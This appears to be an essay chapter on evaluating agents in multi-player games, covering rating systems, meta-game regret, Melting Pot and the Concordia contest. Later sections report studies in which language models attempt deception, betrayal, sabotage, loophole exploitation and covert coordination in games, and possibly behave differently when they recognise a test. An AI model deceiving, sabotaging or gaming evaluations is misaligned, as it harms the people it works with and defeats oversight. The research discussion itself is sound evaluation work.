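Ann always finishes ahead of Ben when Cleo is the third player and behind him when Dan is, though neither is the better player. If Cleo plays in three games out of four and Dan in the fourth, Ann finishes ahead of Ben 75% of the time. If those shares are swapped, she finishes ahead 25% of the time. An organiser could make Ben the favourite by entering more copies of Dan.

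So Long Sucker is a less clear example. Gemini 3 Flash did far better in long games against other models than in games that included a person, but the game lengths and line-ups also differed.

### Elo ratings and their relatives

Researchers often turn results into ratings, so that they can compare agents that have met different opponents. The Elo system, designed for chess, gives each player *i* a rating *r*ᵢ and predicts that *i* will beat *j* with probability

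1 / (1 + 10^((*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)/400))

Under Elo, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win 76% of the time, and one rated 400 points above should win 91%. The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a positive strength *s*, so that *i* beats *j* with probability *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). Setting *s* to 10^(*r*/400), where *r* is a player's rating, gives Elo's formula.

Researchers usually apply Elo to a multi-player game by splitting each result into pairs, so one seven-player game of Diplomacy gives 21 comparisons. The Plackett–Luce model instead predicts the whole finishing order. Each player's chance of coming first is their share of the total strength, and the same rule applies to second place among the remaining players. If Ann, Ben and Cleo have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, they finish in that order with probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3.

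Under either method, Ann's chance of finishing ahead of Ben is the same whoever else is playing (3/5 in this example). Matching violates that assumption. If Cleo fills three quarters of the third seats, Ann's results against Ben give her an Elo rating 191 points above his and a predicted 75% chance of beating him. That prediction is wrong at every table, because she always beats him when Cleo plays and never does when Dan plays.

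A single rating can also mispredict results in two-player games. If three programs play rock-paper-scissors and each always plays a different option, each beats one of the others and loses to the other. Elo therefore rates them equally and predicts even games, though each pairing always has the same winner. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) extends Elo with extra numbers for each player that can represent such cycles.

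Elo can also go wrong when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which agent A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. The order is clear, but the two small advantages do not add up to the large one. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C only about 63% of the time. With one copy, and the same number of games between each pair, the best-fitting ratings predict about 78%. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes real-world games in general as transitive but not additive.

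Lanctot and colleagues suggest treating each game as a ballot that ranks its players, and combining the ballots with a voting rule. They tried this on 31,049 games of Diplomacy between 52,958 people, ranking the players in each game by their final number of supply centres. They built an overall ranking from all but 3,000 of the games, then counted how many pairs of players it put in the wrong order in those 3,000. They repeated this with 50 random splits.

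Copeland's rule, which ranks players by how many others they beat head to head, made the fewest errors and did significantly better than Elo. The Borda count, which gives points for each place, did significantly worse. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) introduced a method that searches for the ranking with the fewest wrong predictions. This method came closest to the best possible ranking on held-out games from a dataset of the same size. All these methods put everyone in a single order and reward collecting centres, which a player aiming for an equal draw may not have been trying to do.

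Ratings can correct some misleading averages. In the no-press tournament that Diplodocus entered, the person with the highest average score, 35%, had played only two games, too few to be included in Bakhtin and colleagues' Elo ranking. But a ranking that adjusts for opponents' strength can't correct for a third player whose habits help one rival more than another.

### Treating the evaluation as a game

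Meta-game evaluation keeps the results for each combination of agents, where a rating would reduce them to one number per agent. Li and Wellman, in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of a training algorithm as a move in a larger game, the meta-game. The payoff is how well the trained agent does against the agents that others chose. Their procedure is as follows:

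1. Train agents with each algorithm several times from different random starting points.
2. Play the trained agents against one another in different combinations, with seats assigned at random.
3. Put the average payoffs in a table and find a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game.
4. Calculate each algorithm's regret, meaning how much less it earns than the best available choice when everyone else follows the equilibrium.
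5. Repeat the analysis with random samples of the training runs, to see how much the results depend on luck.

Several training runs are necessary because one algorithm can produce agents with incompatible habits, as two runs of DORA did in Diplomacy.

An invented two-player example shows how regret can differ from an average score. Each row gives one agent's payoffs against the three possible opponents.

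| Agent | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average against the other two | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Y | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

X has the best average because it scores 9 against Z. But nobody has a reason to choose Z, and Y scores higher than X against both X and Y. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses Y. Against Y, X scores 1 and Y scores 3, so X's regret is 2.

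Whether the results against Z should count depends on which opponents the agent will meet. Li and Wellman give less weight to obviously flawed opponents because they expect them to be rare, but accept that evaluators who have reason to expect a particular weakness should include opponents with that weakness. If a program is meant to play Diplomacy with people, evaluators should therefore test it with people, however far their play is from an equilibrium.

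A meta-game may also have several equilibria, and an agent's regret can depend on which one the evaluator uses. Nash averaging, also from *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, picks the equilibrium that spreads its weight most evenly. To compare agents across a set of tasks, it treats the choice of task as an opponent's move. Lanctot and colleagues found that this could discard most of the evidence. In a comparison of eight agents on 54 Atari games, the method put all its weight on four games and left four agents tied for first.

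The number of possible line-ups is another obstacle. Eight programs can fill a seven-player game in 3,432 ways, even if seats do not matter. A complete table of results for the people in the Diplomacy dataset would need more than 10³² entries.

### Playing with strangers

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) presents a set of tests of how agents play with unfamiliar partners. Agents first learn a game by playing with one another. In most of the tests, the rules stay the same but separately trained bots replace some of the agents.

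In visitor scenarios, the bots are the majority and the tested agents have to fit in with their habits. In resident scenarios, the tested agents are the majority and have to cope with a few bots. Universalization scenarios fill every seat with copies of one agent to test what happens if everyone behaves as it does. An agent that has learned to do only half of a shared job will fail these.

Melting Pot had 21 games for two to sixteen players and about 85 test scenarios. Leibo and colleagues trained three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version that received its own reward and a prosocial version that received the group's average reward. Overall, the prosocial versions did worse in the tests. In stag hunt, for example, two of them did about as well as their selfish counterparts during training, but with unfamiliar partners they scored closer to random play. They had learned only to cooperate,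 so defectors could exploit them.

The exception was Clean Up, another game about who will clean a river, where only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random play.

Prosocial agents may have done worse partly because shared rewards make learning harder. An agent cannot easily tell which of its actions helped, and it may learn to do nothing while the others earn rewards. The main score also counts only the tested agents' rewards. The unfamiliar bots generally earned more when they played with prosocial agents, so some of the behaviour that lowered these agents' scores may have helped the bots.

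The Concordia contest used a similar method to test language model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on the final entries, which 25 teams submitted in late 2024. All the agents used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed on the code around it, which handled tasks such as memory and planning. The agents haggled over prices, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, and played short dilemmas in a reality show.

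On 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen, the average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 to 1 in theory. Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline called the rational agent. The same three agents ranked highest under Elo and three voting methods. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled the skills each scenario required. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required them.

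Several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, so they may have fitted their agents too closely to those scenarios. Gemma 2 also sometimes produced irrelevant text. It is far weaker than current models, so the 0.426 is a poor guide to what current models could score.

### Can one number describe social skill?

If one ability mattered in many social games, a model's rating in some of them should predict its results in others. *Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) tested this with eight language models and 928 games. The models divided the gains from a coalition, agreed on a schedule, shared a limited resource and tried to pick the highest number that nobody else had picked. They also played Survivor, an elimination game based on Diplomacy and Risk. Each game had versions for two to five players. In every round, the players talked in pairs,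 privately predicted one another's moves and then acted.

Shoresh and colleagues compared models that played in the same game, and also models that played separately against identical opponents. The second comparison is fairer when one player lowers everybody's score, because that player may look no worse than the others in the same game.

GPT-5 had the highest Elo rating, 1603, and Mistral Small the lowest, 1420. In 67% of pairs made up of a comparison a model won and one it lost, the ratings had given the win a higher predicted probability. Guessing would achieve 50%. Adding an adjustment for each game raised the figure to 69%, and giving each model up to seven separate skills raised it to at most 70%.

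A common factor explains some, but not most, of the results. The lowest-rated model outscored the highest-rated one about a quarter of the time. Kimi K2 ranked second in Survivor but seventh in the resource-sharing game. With only eight models, it is also hard to tell social skill from general ability. The differences in performance shrank when the models could not talk, which Shoresh and colleagues take as evidence that the games measure more than analytical skill. But a generally stronger model may also write better messages.

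A model's behavior in a match predicted its result better than its rating did. The researchers measured how accurately the model predicted others, how predictable it was, how much its messages influenced others, how much its actions harmed them, and how well it planned and learned. When weighted separately for each game, these measures scored 0.82. Influence and predictability mattered most, while planning and accurate prediction of others mattered least.

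Opponent models may still be useful. A player who understands others may choose more persuasive messages, so some of the benefit of accurate prediction may appear as influence. Influence may also result from success, since players have reason to listen to someone in a strong position. The measure is also rough. Another language model rated influence, planning and learning from 0 to 3, and when a second model repeated the ratings, it gave the same score only 54% of the time.

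### Ability and inclination

Lying in Diplomacy shows that a model can lie, but it is weak evidence that the model will lie to a customer or a colleague. Diplomacy permits lying, as poker permits bluffing, and the model's task is to win.

Instructions and opportunities strongly affect how often a model behaves badly in a game. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes a system that finds, alters or invents games in which a chosen behaviour would be useful. Gu and colleagues told five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7, to play to win, without mentioning that this was an evaluation. The table shows how often the models attempted each behaviour in 204 scenarios. For 60 of these, they could also compare the altered game with a matched control. The last column gives the difference in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

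| Behaviour | Games with an attempt | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 79.6% | +14.7 (−2.7 to 35.1) |
| Deception | 54.8% | +5.9 (−4.5 to 17.6) |
| Betrayal | 49.7% | +9.4 (−15.2 to 31.9) |
| Sabotage | 43.1% | +16.0 (2.0 to 32.0) |
| Exploiting loopholes | 30.3% | +20.0 (1.1 to 44.4) |
| Covert coordination | 13.3% | −0.2 (−4.3 to 3.8) |

The same models often cooperated and often deceived, which is expected when players are told to win games designed to make each behaviour useful. The 54.8% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often they deceive people in ordinary use. Gu and colleagues left out Claude because it refused to take part in some scenarios. That refusal is also evidence about a model's inclinations, but the attempt rates do not include it.

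The study also tested whether a model's behaviour in a new game could be predicted from the game's description and the model's identity. It measured the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Forecasting each behaviour's usual frequency scored 0.214. The best forecaster, a language model that had seen 16 examples, scored 0.197 on 16 unfamiliar games, a small improvement that could be due to chance.

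Shoresh and colleagues also found that behaviour changed considerably between games. Each model's profile on their measures of social behaviour had an average correlation of 0.27 across different games. When they changed only the story, for example from cowboys to pirates, the correlation between each model's average profiles was 0.8. A model's behaviour under one set of rules is therefore a limited guide to its behaviour under another, even when both are games.

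Neither study tested the same model in both a game and real work, which would have provided direct evidence about transfer. Gu and colleagues warn that conclusions from games may not generalise, and cite research that compared people's choices in laboratory games with their behaviour elsewhere.

The gap between game scores and real-world ability may be especially wide for foreign policy, which Diplomacy appears to resemble. Pozniak and Sania (2026) point out in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that real states have no fixed list of moves and can negotiate away the institutions that enforce the rules. States also pursue several goals at once, and nobody can observe what would have happened under another policy. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records and found only 12 papers that directly addressed evaluating AI for foreign policy. They recommend testing limited parts of the work separately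 and distinguishing what a system can do from what it tends to do under realistic incentives.

### The same payoffs with a different story

Researchers can also study inclination by replacing the board game with a realistic decision. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 two-player scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks, down from 2,009 in an earlier version. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. That scenario has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, and others follow five other standard games, including stag hunt and chicken.

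When 15 models each played against themselves, they reached the outcome with the highest joint payoff in 61% of cases, compared with 62% in the earlier version. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average was 47%, but Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Results were six points lower on average when different models played each other, mostly because the more cooperative models did worse.

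This design tests choices in serious situations, but it leaves out most of what makes multi-player games difficult. Players don't have to find a partner, keep one over many turns or choose between two rivals. Cooperation in a two-player game usually coincides with the highest joint payoff, but in a three-player game two players can cooperate against the third.

The results also depended on how the scenario described the same game. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of outcomes with the highest joint payoff by 10.6 points. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and left only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the models chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, 91% of the time. A test in abstract games could therefore make a model look much more selfish than a test with realistic stories. Shuffling the options also lowered success by 10.5 points in games where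 the players only had to make the same choice.

Some failures came from responding to the other player. In chicken, each player wants to go straight if the other swerves, but if both go straight they crash, which is the worst outcome. Crashes rose from 6% to 38% when the models received contracts and to 26% when they received messages, because each often went straight after learning that the other would swerve.

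A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Claude Sonnet 5 read the written reasoning of ten models and judged that they had noticed the test and changed their behaviour in 0.34% of samples. No model exceeded 2%. But a model can recognise a test without writing this down, so these low rates do not rule out an effect. A stronger check would add or remove signs of a test while keeping the decision the model faces the same, and measure whether its choices change.

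### Controls for a convincing study

A study of how well agents model each other needs to rule out other explanations for a high score. Five controls would help:

- Use unfamiliar opponents. The agent should play with people and with programs that trained separately, both as one newcomer among them and as part of the majority. Results among copies may depend on shared habits.
- Swap the seats. Each agent should take the same seats against the same opponents, since a good starting position or a helpful neighbour can look like skill. Three players can sit in only six orders, but seven can sit in 5,040, so a study of Diplomacy may have to assign countries at random.
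- Vary the scoring. Researchers can keep the position but change whether only a win counts, survivors share a draw equally or everyone can gain together. An agent that understands the others should change its predictions when all the players learn the new rule.
- Include a baseline without an opponent model. The baseline should have the same evaluation function and computing time, but use a fixed assumption about everyone else. In the eight-game search comparison, paranoid search often beat max^n although its assumption about the opponents was false, so winning alone cannot show that an agent's predictions are accurate.
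- Measure the predictions directly. Before each turn, the agent should give probabilities for the others' moves and state what it thinks they want. Researchers can compare the forecasts with the actual moves, and with forecasts based on how an average player behaves. They should also run games without these questions, because answering them may change how the agent plays.

An agent that predicts other players more accurately does not always get better results. In Spades, prob-max^n learned to recognise many of its opponents but did not win significantly more often. A study therefore needs to measure both predictions and results, and it should include games in which one player's motives change partway through. If Ben stops helping Ann and starts helping Cleo, researchers can count how many turns pass before Ann's predictions change, and how many more before she stops relying on him.
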